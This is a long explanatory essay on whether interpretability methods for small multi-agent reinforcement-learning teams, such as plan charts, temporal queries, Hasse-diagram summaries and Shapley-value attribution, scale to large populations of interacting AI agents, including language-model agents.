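# Whether explanation methods for small agent teams scale to large populations of interacting AI agents

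## What has to be explained, and what changes when there are many agents

A multi-agent system is a set of programs or robots that share an environment, so each one's actions change the situation the others face. Examples include robots that share the aisles of a warehouse and chatbots that write to one another. Explanation methods for these systems aim to tell a person why the agents acted as they did. The work is young, and Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) still described interpretability in their field as "anecdotal" in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Most tests so far have involved a handful of agents in a small artificial world. Whether the same methods can explain hundreds or thousands of agents depends on what one wants from an explanation and on what grows besides the number of agents, such as how many different people built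 them and how long they run.

### Three robots on a grid

The worked example in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Three robots, one flying and two driving, move around a gridworld, which is an artificial world made of squares. The map also contains a victim, a fire and an obstacle. Rescuing the victim takes the flying robot and one driving robot together. Clearing the obstacle takes both driving robots. Any robot can put out the fire alone, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it.

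Each robot is an agent. At every step it receives an observation, such as the contents of the neighbouring squares, and takes an action, such as moving north, waiting or fighting the fire. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Its trajectory is the record of what it observed and did over a run.

These policies are learned through reinforcement learning. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in one environment. The three actions that the robots take at the same step form a joint action, and a joint policy gives the probability of each joint action in every joint state of the robots.

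A language-model agent also fits this scheme, but its parts are different. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define it as a large language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of state. Its observations are mostly text, such as instructions, tool results and messages from other agents. Its policy is how the model and harness together respond to that text. Its trajectory is a transcript, which a person can at least read, whereas a robot's trajectory may contain only coordinates and action codes.

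The three robots are a team, meaning a small, fixed set of agents, usually fewer than ten, trained or assigned to work on known tasks. A population has hundreds to millions of interacting agents, which may not share a designer or a plan. Some systems fall between these sizes. The simulated societies that van Duijn and colleagues survey range from a town of 25 language-model agents to a social-media simulator that supports a million. A population is open if agents can join or leave during the study.

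### What an explanation is for, and how to test one

Suppose the rescue fails because the flying robot hovers over the victim and no driving robot arrives. The engineer who trained the robots wants to find the fault. The crew that sends them out tomorrow wants to know whether it will happen again, and an investigator may want to know whom to hold responsible. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide such uses into debugging, which includes investigating faults after deployment, and teaming, where people need explanations for coordination, trust or accountability. They warn that an explanation that helps a researcher debug may not help an ordinary user decide how far to trust the agent. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also lists assigning blame as a use, along with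 justification and persuasion. The last two are less comfortable uses because a persuasive explanation need not be true.

People also differ in what they want explained. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates an agent's behaviour (why it took this action in this situation) from the outcomes of that behaviour, such as the reward it collected. These two questions are more closely related for one robot than for a group. Someone can know why each of the three robots moved as it did and still not understand why none of them reached the victim.

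Four tests apply to every method discussed below: whether the explanation is faithful, whether it is complete, whether it is short enough to read, and whether it helps a person predict what happens next.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on a model's risk prediction. They also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, because an explanation simplifies the real process, losing information, and so will deviate from it somewhere. They call instead for a graded measure of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Even a graded measure has to be indirect,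 because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that evaluators use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

The tests of completeness and brevity conflict. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers, lists both among its twelve properties of a good explanation, under the mottos "the whole truth" and "less is more". The trajectories of the three robots are a complete record of their behaviour, and for a run of thirty steps someone could read them. The same kind of record for 1,200 agents over several days is just as complete but too long for anyone to read.

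The simplest way to test prediction is to show people an explanation, ask them for the agent's next action, and count the correct answers. Gyevnar and Towers like this test because it is easy to verify and works in many environments. But they note that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person could get many next actions right without understanding the larger plan. Asking for the agent's goal or next sub-goal partly avoids this problem. With a large population, most people want to know how a macro indicator will change, rather than what any one agent will do next. A macro indicator is a single number that describes the whole group, such as average activity or the spread of opinion.

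An explanation can improve people's judgements without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would judge the answers better because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights more, yet the highlighted words had no part in the model's decision. Similarly, the explanation "the driving robot waits for the flying one" could predict every run so far even if the driving robot in fact waits a fixed ten steps, but it would fail when the flying robot was late.

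### Counting joint actions and pairs

Researchers usually explain the difficulty of large groups by counting joint actions. If each agent can choose among five actions, three agents have $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$ joint actions at every step. In general, $N$ agents with $m$ actions each have $m^N$. With five actions each, nine agents have $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$ joint actions, and 1,200 agents have about $10^{839}$, too many for any computer to list. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this growth as the reason that learning a separate value for every joint action is rarely practical. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that as the number of agents grows, each agent knows a smaller part of the situation and it becomes harder to say which agent deserves credit for a result.

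The number of pairs of agents grows much more slowly, as $N(N-1)/2$. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and 1,200 agents form 719,400. A computer can easily go through that many, but a person who gave each pair one minute would need about 500 days without a break. An explanation that covers every pair therefore fails the test of brevity at much smaller population sizes than those at which it becomes impractical to compute.

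None of this settles whether explanation is possible, because a method need not list every possible joint action. The group takes exactly one at each step, so a run of 1,000 steps contains at most 1,000 different joint actions, whether there are nine agents or 1,200. The record grows from 9,000 individual actions to 1.2 million, which is a lot of data but not an unusual amount. The astronomical number of possible joint actions matters only for questions about what the agents would have done in situations that never arose, and even then a method may need only a few well-chosen cases.

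The three-robot example shows how much smaller the description can be. Boggess and colleagues describe each situation by six yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim or whether the rescue is complete, and record only the situations the trained robots reach. This gives 63 states and 577 transitions. For 19 warehouse robots, the largest group they tried, they needed 114 states and 1,500 transitions, although 19 agents with five actions each have about 19 trillion possible joint actions. So the exponential formula is a poor guide to how big a usable description has to be, at least for agents like these.

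But this saving requires that the user know the tasks well enough to supply the features, that the policies stay fixed while the researcher samples their behaviour, and that the features cover everything the explanation needs to include. These conditions hold for three robots on a grid, but most of them could fail even if the number of agents stayed the same.

### Other ways for a group to get harder

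A thousand copies of one policy may be easier to explain than ten policies from ten developers. If 1,200 agents are interchangeable, so that only the number taking each action matters, the $10^{839}$ joint actions reduce to about 87 billion possible tallies, each consisting of five numbers, one for each action. Differences between the agents undo this reduction. They can also change the outcome. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a result by Okawa on debates among language models, where a mixture of different agents suppressed the shift towards a shared, biased norm.

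Learning during the run is a separate problem. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a single agent's environment and rewards shift as the other agents update their policies. An explanation that was faithful one day can be false the next, even if the number of agents and the tasks stay the same. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that language-model agents differ, because their weights stay fixed while they interact and they adapt through the text in their context. Fixed weights remove one source of drift, but a model with a growing memory can still answer the same message differently a week later.

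The set of agents to be explained may also change over time or be unknown. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) surveyed methods that agents use to predict one another, and virtually all of them assumed a constant number of agents that all start together. *Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2017) studies agents that repeatedly average their values with one another. It shows that arrivals and departures keep the system from settling, and that an approximate answer that is right most of the time may be more useful than an exact one that would hold only if membership stayed fixed. Outside the laboratory, there may be no list of members. *Xeno-Interpretability* mentions a public investigation that found about 18,000 posts on a site called DSE Wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems, but the number of agents can't be determined from the number of posts.

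The record also grows with time, regardless of the number of agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats persistence as a defining property of current agentic systems, which run for long periods and accumulate state and experience. Two such agents running for a month can produce a longer record than fifty robots running for a minute, and the cause of an action may appear thousands of lines before it. Ferrarotti and colleagues identify prompt length, loss of coherence and the cost of running the models as the limits on scaling groups of language models. For reinforcement learners, they identify the explosion of joint states and actions as the limit.

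Finally, a group can show emergent behaviour, which is a pattern that arises from interaction and that no agent was given or adopted as a goal. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) argues that populations of language models show dynamics that are absent in isolated models. Size alone does not produce emergent behaviour, since a million agents that never interact have no group behaviour to explain. But where it occurs, a faithful account of each agent can still miss the group's pattern.

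Asking whether a method scales therefore means asking at least six questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. A chart can show the plan of 19 warehouse robots, but it goes out of date if the robots keep learning. A model that tracks only the share of agents taking each action may handle a million similar agents, but it will miss a single unusual agent that started a problem.

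### What a team study can take for granted

Team studies avoid most of these problems because of how their tasks are set up. A typical example is level-based foraging, a standard gridworld in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). Agents and items have levels, and agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Each version of the game fixes the number of agents and items in advance. Anyone explaining a run already knows what the agents were supposed to do. *Work Agents* (2026) places such tasks at one end of a range. At the other end are tasks in which the agent has to find out while working which objects, rules and other actors matter, and anyone explaining its behaviour has to find this out too.

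A simulator is perhaps the most valuable of these advantages, because it lets researchers do a counterfactual re-run, in which they run the system again with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. Some large groups have one too. Ferrarotti and colleagues expect researchers to change prompts and replay interactions in simulated groups of language models, though they caution that one agent's actions affect the others, which breaks the standard assumptions of causal inference. Researchers cannot replay a population that is working on live websites, among people and other companies' agents.

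| Assumption | In a team study | In a population study | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known tasks | The designer sets them in advance | Agents may discover, change or disagree about them | Choosing which features an explanation mentions |
| Complete records | The simulator logs every observation and action | Logs may omit outside agents, private messages or whole periods | Tracing a result back to its source |
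| Frozen policies | Training has ended before the study begins | Agents may learn, gather memories or receive updates | Applying today's explanation tomorrow |
| A simulator | The researcher can restart and alter any run | Often missing, or only a rough copy of the real setting | Testing whether a supposed cause made a difference |

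## Summaries and answers to questions about a team's plan

Before sending three robots into a burning building, a crew would want to know the robots' plan, including which robot does what, with which others, and in what order. In 2022 Boggess and colleagues published the first of three methods that produce such plans and answer questions about them. Each method records a trained team's behavior, reduces the record to the tasks the robots completed, and turns the result into a chart or a sentence. The methods don't use the internals of the robots' neural networks, so they should work with any training algorithm, but they can only show which conditions came before an action, not what in the network led to it.

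### A chart of the most likely run

The 2022 method starts from a single joint policy and the 63 states that the three robots reached under it. Each state consists of 18 yes-or-no values, six for each robot, which would allow $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ combinations. The method counts how often one state followed another in the sampled runs to get a probability for each transition, producing a small map of the policy's behaviour.

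Even this map is too big to read, so the method looks for the most probable path from the start to a state in which all the tasks are complete. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. If each transition with probability $p$ is given a length of $-\log p$, the most probable path is the shortest, and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm can find it. In the three-robot mission this path has eight states. The method then drops every step at which no robot finished a task, which leaves a chart with three columns. First the flying robot and a driving robot rescue the victim, then the two driving robots clear the obstacle, and finally the flying robot puts out the fire.

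For 19 warehouse robots, the chart has 19 rows and two columns, so a person could still read it. But the most probable path may still be unlikely. The warehouse path has 15 states, and if the robots took each of its 14 transitions with a probability of 0.8, they would follow the whole path in only about 4% of runs, yet the chart would look the same as if they followed it every time.

The method also answers questions about when agents do something, why they don't do it in a given situation, and what they do under given conditions. To answer "When does the flying robot rescue the victim?", the method sorts the recorded states into those where the policy sometimes chooses the rescue and those where it never does, and writes each state's features as a row of ones and zeros. It then runs the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which simplifies yes-or-no formulas. If two rows in the first group differ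 in only one feature, that feature makes no difference, so the algorithm merges the rows and drops it. A template turns the simplified formula into a sentence.

A plain version of this, which the researchers adapted from earlier work on single robots, did badly. It answered that the flying robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and the first driving robot either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. This answer leaves out the main point, that a driving robot has to help. For "when" and "why not" questions, the plain version also failed to finish within an hour in search and rescue with four robots and in every setting with five or more.

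Boggess and colleagues fixed both problems with a filter that keeps only the robots, features and joint actions that matter to the question. For the rescue question, it cuts the 18 yes-or-no values to six. With the filter, answering a "when" question for the 19 warehouse robots took about four seconds on a laptop. However, someone must first specify that a rescue requires the flying robot and a driving robot, so an answer that mentions cooperation partly repeats what the user put in. Such an answer is fine when the user knows the rules of the mission, but it won't reveal a partnership that nobody expected.

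The researchers tested the charts and answers on 116 people. With the chart, participants answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly, compared with 0.9 with an animation of the same path. With the filtered answers, they averaged 5.2 of 6 correct, compared with 2.3 with the plain ones. The study's missions used grids of 3 by 6 and 6 by 6 squares, so the researchers did not test whether people can use the chart with 19 rows.

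### Asking for a different order

A user who sees the plan may prefer another one. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) presents a method that checks whether the robots could follow the user's alternative and, if they couldn't, explains why.

In their example, robots II and III put out a fire, robots I and II then clear an obstacle, and robots I and III finally rescue a victim. The user asks why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle first, after which robot I would rescue the victim alone and robots II and III would fight the fire. The method turns this request into a formula:

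$$P_{>0}\,[\,\Diamond(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond(\tau_2 \wedge \Diamond\,\tau_3))\,]$$

Here $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ each stand for a task and the robots that should do it, $\Diamond$ means "eventually", and $P_{>0}$ means "with a probability above zero". The user doesn't have to mention every task, since the robots may do the others at any time. A model checker, a program that searches a model exhaustively, then checks whether any path through the map of sampled behaviour fits the formula.

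If the method finds no way to satisfy the request, the researchers may simply not have sampled enough. The method therefore returns to the states that match most of the request so far, preferring those with few samples, and runs the policy again from there. In the experiments it did this ten times, for up to 50 steps each time. If the request still fails, the method finds the first task that goes wrong and compares the sampled states in which robots completed that task with the other states. In the example, the first explanation is that the robots have to put out the fire before they clear the obstacle. The method changes the request to fit, checks it again, and finds that robot I also needs robot III's help with the victim. After a second change the request is feasible, and the method stops.

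Boggess and colleagues claim that a "yes" is always right because every transition in the map comes from at least one decision that the policy made, but the map can join parts of different runs into a path that the policy may never follow. Suppose that in one run the robots complete tasks A, B and C in that order and then get stuck. In another run, with the same robots on each task, they complete B, A, C and then D. Both runs pass through the state in which A, B and C are complete, so the map contains the path A, B, C, D, although neither run followed it. For a "no", the researchers claim only that it is right with high probability if the extra runs are numerous and long enough.

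The largest test had nine agents and five tasks, and the agents had to stand on pressure plates to open doors for one another. Confirming a feasible request took 1.4 seconds, and explaining an infeasible one with three faults took 126.8 seconds, which is acceptable for an engineer but slow for a crew in the field. The map for these nine agents had only 132 states, while the map for four warehouse robots with eight tasks had 1,089. In these tests, the size of the map depended more on how many ways the agents could complete their tasks than on the number of agents.

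In the worst case, each explanation takes on the order of $3^{NG}/\sqrt{NG}$ steps for $N$ agents and $G$ tasks, or about $4 \times 10^{20}$ steps for nine agents and five tasks. No computer can run that many steps in two minutes, so the trained team must have been far from the worst case. A less orderly group might be closer to it.

In one study, 88 people judged whether a new plan was feasible. They got 3.1 of 4 questions right with these explanations and 0.6 with a method adapted from single-agent work. The study's design accounts for part of the gap, because the adapted method reports only the first fault in a plan, and two of the four plans in each trial had several. The baseline score is also strangely low. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and guessing randomly between "yes" and "no" would have given two right answers on average. Beating such a weak baseline is only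 modest evidence that the new explanations are good, although 3.1 is a respectable score on its own.

### Three robots without a shared clock

Both of these methods assume one joint policy and a record of what all the robots did at each step. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) dropped these assumptions in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In their setting, each agent has its own policy, sees only the squares near it, and keeps its own record without a common clock. This is closer to how separate agents work in practice, but nobody can simply line up the records step by step.

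Suppose three robots return from a mission. From the rewards and changes of situation in each robot's trajectory, the method extracts a list of completed tasks:

- Robot 1 cleared the obstacle and then rescued the victim.
- Robot 2 cleared the obstacle, put out the fire and then delivered supplies.
- Robot 3 put out the fire and then rescued the victim.

The method assumes that robots sharing a task finish it at the same moment, so shared tasks link the separate lists. Here, robots 1 and 2 share the obstacle, robots 2 and 3 share the fire, and robots 1 and 3 share the victim.

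The method builds a graph from the lists, beginning with an empty starting node. Robot 1's list adds nodes for the obstacle and the victim, with arrows from the start to the obstacle and from the obstacle to the victim. The obstacle already has a node, so the method adds robot 2's name to it, then creates nodes for the fire and the supplies, with arrows from the obstacle to the fire and from the fire to the supplies. Robot 3 needs no new nodes, so the method adds its name to the fire and the victim and draws arrows from the start to the fire and from the fire to the victim.

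Two of the six arrows are now redundant. The arrow from the start to the fire adds nothing, because the start already leads to the fire through the obstacle. Likewise, the obstacle already leads to the victim through the fire. The method deletes both arrows, a step that mathematicians call transitive reduction, and what remains is a Hasse diagram:

$$\text{start} \to \text{obstacle}_{1,2} \to \text{fire}_{2,3} \to \{\text{victim}_{1,3},\ \text{supplies}_{2}\}$$

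The small numbers identify the robots that did each task. No arrows lead between the victim and the supplies, so the records don't show which came first.

Now a user asks, "When do robots 1 and 3 rescue the victim?" The user or engineer first has to name the features that might matter. The method then gives each node a row of ones and zeros, depending on what has happened on the way to it:

| Node | Robot 1 rescues victim | Robot 3 rescues victim | Obstacle cleared | Fire out | Supplies delivered |
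|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Supplies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Victim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (uncertain) |

Nobody knows whether robot 2 had delivered the supplies before the rescue. The method enters a 1 as a precaution and stores the uncertainty separately. It then runs Quine–McCluskey to separate the victim's row from the others. The template uses "must" for certain features and "may" for uncertain ones. Following the paper's example, the answer would be that robots 1 and 3 must take part, that clearing the obstacle and putting out the fire must come first, and that delivering the supplies may also have to come first.

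The "must" in this answer is stronger than the evidence, because it means only that something came first in every run the researchers sampled. Robot 3 may just have passed the fire on its way to the victim. In a second run, the fire might burn out by itself, so robot 2 would go straight from the obstacle to the supplies and robot 3 would go straight to the victim. The two rows for the victim would then differ only in the fire column, and the algorithm would merge them and drop the fire from the answer. Finding out whether the fire blocks the rescue would require running the mission again without the fire.

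The method answers "why not" questions the same way, but with the groups swapped. If the user asks why robots 1 and 3 don't rescue the victim when only the obstacle is out of the way, the method describes how that situation differs from the successful rescues. The answer would be that they must put out the fire first and may also have to wait for the supplies.

"What" questions are simpler and need no minimization. In the diagram, arrows lead from the fire directly to the victim and the supplies, so the method reports both as tasks that follow the fire. No arrow leaves the victim, but the rescue and the supply delivery have no fixed order, so the method answers "What do the robots do after the rescue?" by saying that they may deliver the supplies.

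### A guarantee about one run

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram is a correct and complete summary. For a path $\rho$ through the diagram, $\rho^i$ is the part that involves robot $i$. The diagram is correct if, for every path and every robot, $\rho^i$ is either empty or keeps the order of that robot's task list. It is complete if every robot has some path for which $\rho^i$ equals its full task list. In the example, the path from the start through the obstacle and the fire to the supplies contains everything robot 2 did. For robot 1, the same path contains only the obstacle, which is the first task on its list.

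The theorem holds for one recorded run, or episode, so it doesn't guarantee what the same robots will do in later runs. It also doesn't cover the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions, which combine many runs. For the recorded run, it guarantees that the diagram matches the task lists, so if the method misreads a reward and lists the wrong task, the diagram will show the wrong task too.

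The algorithm also identifies a task only by its name. If robot 2 delivered supplies, put out a fire and delivered supplies again, the algorithm would assign the second delivery to the existing node, and the arrows would form a cycle, which a Hasse diagram can't contain. If two robots delivered supplies separately under the same name, the diagram would make it look as if they had worked together. Giving every delivery its own name avoids both problems. That is easy when the designer has placed a few numbered items on a grid, but harder when agents can repeat a step any number of times.

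### Tasks and features cost more than agents

For $N$ agents and $T$ tasks, building one diagram takes at most on the order of $N \cdot T^2 + T^4$ steps. The first term is for adding the agents' lists, and the second is for finding redundant arrows. Ignoring constant factors, nine agents and seven tasks take $441 + 2{,}401 = 2{,}842$ steps. With 1,200 agents and the same seven tasks, the total is about 61,000 steps, which a computer can still do in well under a second. With nine agents and 1,200 tasks, it is about $2 \times 10^{12}$ steps, or 35 minutes at a billion steps per second.

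In a real population, the number of tasks usually grows with the number of agents. Even then, the formula is probably too pessimistic, because each arrow comes from one entry in one agent's list. If 1,200 agents each did ten tasks of their own, the graph would have 12,000 arrows, far fewer than the worst case of about 144 million. A computer could process a graph with 12,000 arrows in seconds.

The "when" answers are harder to compute. With $F$ features, Quine–McCluskey can take on the order of $3^F/\ln F$ steps, which is about 26,000 for 10 features. For 20 features it is about 1.2 billion, or a little over a second at a billion steps per second. For 40 features it is about $3.3 \times 10^{18}$, which would take more than a century at the same speed. Adding agents can add features, because "robot 3 rescues the victim" is a feature. A question about what 40 named agents do together therefore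 involves at least 40 features.

The experiments by Boggess and colleagues never came near these limits. In all four test environments, their method processed 100 episodes and produced its summaries in under a second, and it answered each question in under a second. At the sizes they tested, the method's other problems therefore matter more than computing time.

### When the output becomes too much to read

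For the comparison with older methods, the researchers used an existing single-agent method to draw a separate graph for each agent, then placed the graphs side by side. The figures below come from the largest version of each environment, and the node counts for the Hasse diagrams are averages per episode.

| Environment | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in Hasse diagram | Nodes in baseline | Features in "when" answer (certain / uncertain) | Features in baseline answer |
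|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 / 2 | 54 |
| Level-based foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 / 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 / 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 / 3 | 20 |

Each Hasse diagram covers one episode, while the baseline pools 100, so their node counts aren't directly comparable. The 100 search-and-rescue episodes produced 100 different diagrams with about 800 nodes in total, more than the baseline's 534. A Hasse diagram always has one node per task plus a start node, and the diagrams in these tests are small because the designers defined at most 19 tasks. A diagram of one episode with 1,200 agents and ten tasks per agent would have 12,001 nodes.

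Boggess and colleagues suggest coping with variation between runs by simulating several episodes and showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. But if all 100 diagrams are different, none is the most frequent. They point out that the 100 diagrams have only six different numbers of arrows and treat this as a sign of regularity. It is a weak sign, since two diagrams with the same number of arrows can differ in who did each task and in what order. Some of the variety probably comes from the robots' names, because nine robots can divide seven tasks in many ways. A diagram without names might repeat more often, but it couldn't show a user which robots work together.

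The method failed differently in the warehouse, which had a team of only four robots. The "when" answer contained 153 features, all uncertain, which the researchers attribute to highly asynchronous execution. The diagrams had 19 arrows for 20 nodes, the fewest that could connect them, so branches never rejoined after splitting. Without later shared tasks to connect the robots' records, the method can't determine what happened before what. An answer listing 153 things that may need to happen reflects this uncertainty accurately, but nobody could use it.

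A "what" answer in search and rescue also ruled out almost nothing when the agents had trained independently. It listed one certain successor and seven possible ones, in an environment with only seven tasks.

The user studies only partly show how well people can use these summaries. In the first, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. The researchers had converted the Hasse diagrams into a table of robots and tasks and a list of ordering rules, and they showed only the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes. They presented the baseline as flowcharts, so some of the difference in scores may come from the format. In the nine-robot search-and-rescue setting, three plans would have covered only three of 100 episodes.

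The second study, with 21 participants, tested the answers on a mission with four agents and four tasks. People did much better with the new answers than with the baseline on all three types of question. But one type asked them to select every task that could come next, and the baseline left out the uncertain tasks, so its readers lacked some of the information they needed. The participants also never saw an answer like the one with 153 features.

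None of these studies checks whether the robots' behaviour follows from the explanation. A newer method, *MEASE* (Khaing, Geng and colleagues, 2026), allows a more direct test. It learns recurring patterns of joint behaviour from recorded episodes and turns them into instructions about when to do what. Agents following these instructions achieved 93% of the original policy's performance. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a questionnaire, although agents can reach a similar score by behaving differently. Responses from 31 people also supported the explanations' clarity and usefulness.

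### Choosing the agents in advance

Boggess and colleagues conclude that their method is scalable, "even in large environments with many agents and tasks". This is fair by the standards of their field, since most work on explaining reinforcement learning deals with one agent. But "many" here means at most nine agents or 19 tasks, and no test combined the two. The 19 warehouse robots of 2022 remain the largest team in the three papers, and were the most the simulator allowed. When the agents learned independently, training had convergence problems in the larger environments, so the researchers had to use five foraging agents instead of nine and three warehouse robots instead of four. These results support a claim about computing time for teams, but not a claim about populations.

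In *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a short overview of her own research, Boggess (2025) writes that explanations are difficult to present when there are many agents, and that answers about decentralized policies can be long and tiring to read. She proposes using language models to shorten these answers, while guarding against invented details.

As another remedy, the 2026 paper proposes summarizing only the agents and tasks that the user cares about, such as the robots near a rescue worker. This would make the diagrams smaller, but it can also change their content. If the user leaves out robot 2 in the three-robot example, robot 1 appears to clear the obstacle alone, the supplies disappear, and the diagram no longer shows that the robots cleared the obstacle before they put out the fire. The theorem still holds, because the diagram agrees with the lists of robots 1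 and 3, but it doesn't guarantee that the user has included every agent that mattered. Any study of a chosen subset carries this risk.

A rescue worker can choose which robots to include by distance, because a robot three streets away is unlikely to affect the next few minutes. Distance may not help with agents that exchange messages over a network. Someone who investigates 1,200 of them after an incident usually wants to find out which ones were involved, but would need to know that before the method could help. Tasks also have to be identified in advance. If some of the warehouse robots began to block an aisle and nobody had listed blocking as a task, it would not appear in any diagram, however many robots the user selected.

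## Dividing a group outcome among its agents

Attribution divides a group outcome, measured as a single number such as a team's reward or the amount of talk about a topic, into shares for the individual agents. An investigator doesn't have to choose which agents to examine in advance and can start with those that have the largest shares. For small teams, researchers calculate the shares by running the team repeatedly with some agents removed. A newer method handles more than a million agents without these runs, but its shares mean something different.

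### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule in 1953 for players who cooperate and then split what they earn. Suppose the three rescue robots earn six points for saving the victim, which requires the flying robot and at least one driving robot. The rule considers every order in which the robots could join the mission one at a time, and gives each robot the average number of points that its arrival adds. In four of the six possible orders, the flying robot arrives after a driving robot and adds all six points. In the other two, the flying robot comes first and the next driving robot adds the six points. The flying robot therefore gets 4 points and each driving robot gets 1.

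In general, let $N$ be the set of all $n$ agents, and let $v(S)$ be the outcome that a coalition $S$, meaning any subset of the agents, reaches without the others. The Shapley value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference in brackets is what agent $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before agent $i$.

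The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole outcome, here $4 + 1 + 1 = 6$.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share, as the driving robots do.
- Dummy: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. A fourth robot with a flat battery would get zero.
- Linearity: if the outcome is the sum of two parts, an agent's share is the sum of its shares in the parts. If the mission also paid points for putting out the fire, one could divide those separately and add them on.

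None of these axioms concerns a particular run. If one driving robot carries out the rescue while the other waits behind the wall, each still gets 1 point, because either could have done it. The Shapley value measures what agents are worth to the team in general, so it is more useful to an engineer deciding whether a robot is worth its cost than to an investigator studying an incident, which is a single run.

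### Sampling coalitions on small teams

The sum in the formula covers every coalition, and $n$ agents form $2^n$ of them. A researcher can simulate all 512 coalitions of nine agents one by one, but 1,200 agents form about $10^{361}$. Each coalition also needs many runs if the agents or their surroundings behave partly at random.

Sampling avoids most of this computation. To estimate one agent's share, the researcher picks a random coalition, runs it once with the agent and once without, and records the difference in reward. The average of $M$ such differences approximates the Shapley value, so $n$ agents need $2Mn$ runs. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) tested this on small teams trained by reinforcement learning. With $M = 1{,}000$, five agents took about ten hours on a desktop processor, or 3.6 seconds per run. At the same speed, 1,200 agents would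 need 2.4 million runs and 100 days. That is far fewer runs than $10^{361}$, but 100 days is an optimistic estimate because a run with 1,200 agents takes longer than a run with five.

The estimates were accurate where they could be checked. In one game, three predators chased a faster prey, and the sampled values differed from the exact ones by 5% on average. When the predators had different speeds, the faster ones got higher values, as they should. The slowest predator's estimate was off by 53%, but this matters little because its true value was close to zero.

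In a second game, six agents harvested apples. Five had nearly equal Shapley values, and the sixth had a value close to zero. The researchers saw the sixth agent wandering around the map without picking any apples. When they removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. This is the kind of useful result Shapley values should give, and the team's total reward alone would not have shown that one agent was contributing almost nothing.

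But there is no set way to run a trained team without one of its members. Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes for a missing agent: standing still, acting at random, and copying the actions of another agent. In the apple game, the values under standing still and under random actions differed by an average of 73 reward units per agent. That is about an agent's whole share, since an equal split of 450 units among six agents would be 75 each. The researchers prefer standing still because random agents bump into walls and strip trees bare, which lowers the reward of any coalition they are in. That is sensible for apple picking, but in a population of language-model agents, a silent agent can leave others waiting for a reply, so standing still isn't always neutral either.

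Heuillet and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't explain a single episode or a single action, because it averages over many games.

### Finding the agent behind a failed task

Developers of language-model teams usually need to explain a single run that just failed. Researchers have built a different kind of attribution for this purpose, which looks for the one agent and the one step that caused the failure instead of dividing the result among the agents.

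Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems into a benchmark called Who&When. For each run, experts marked the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly finds that, of all US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake appears in the final answer. The agents that repeat "Quincy" are also wrong, but the decisive error is the misreading.

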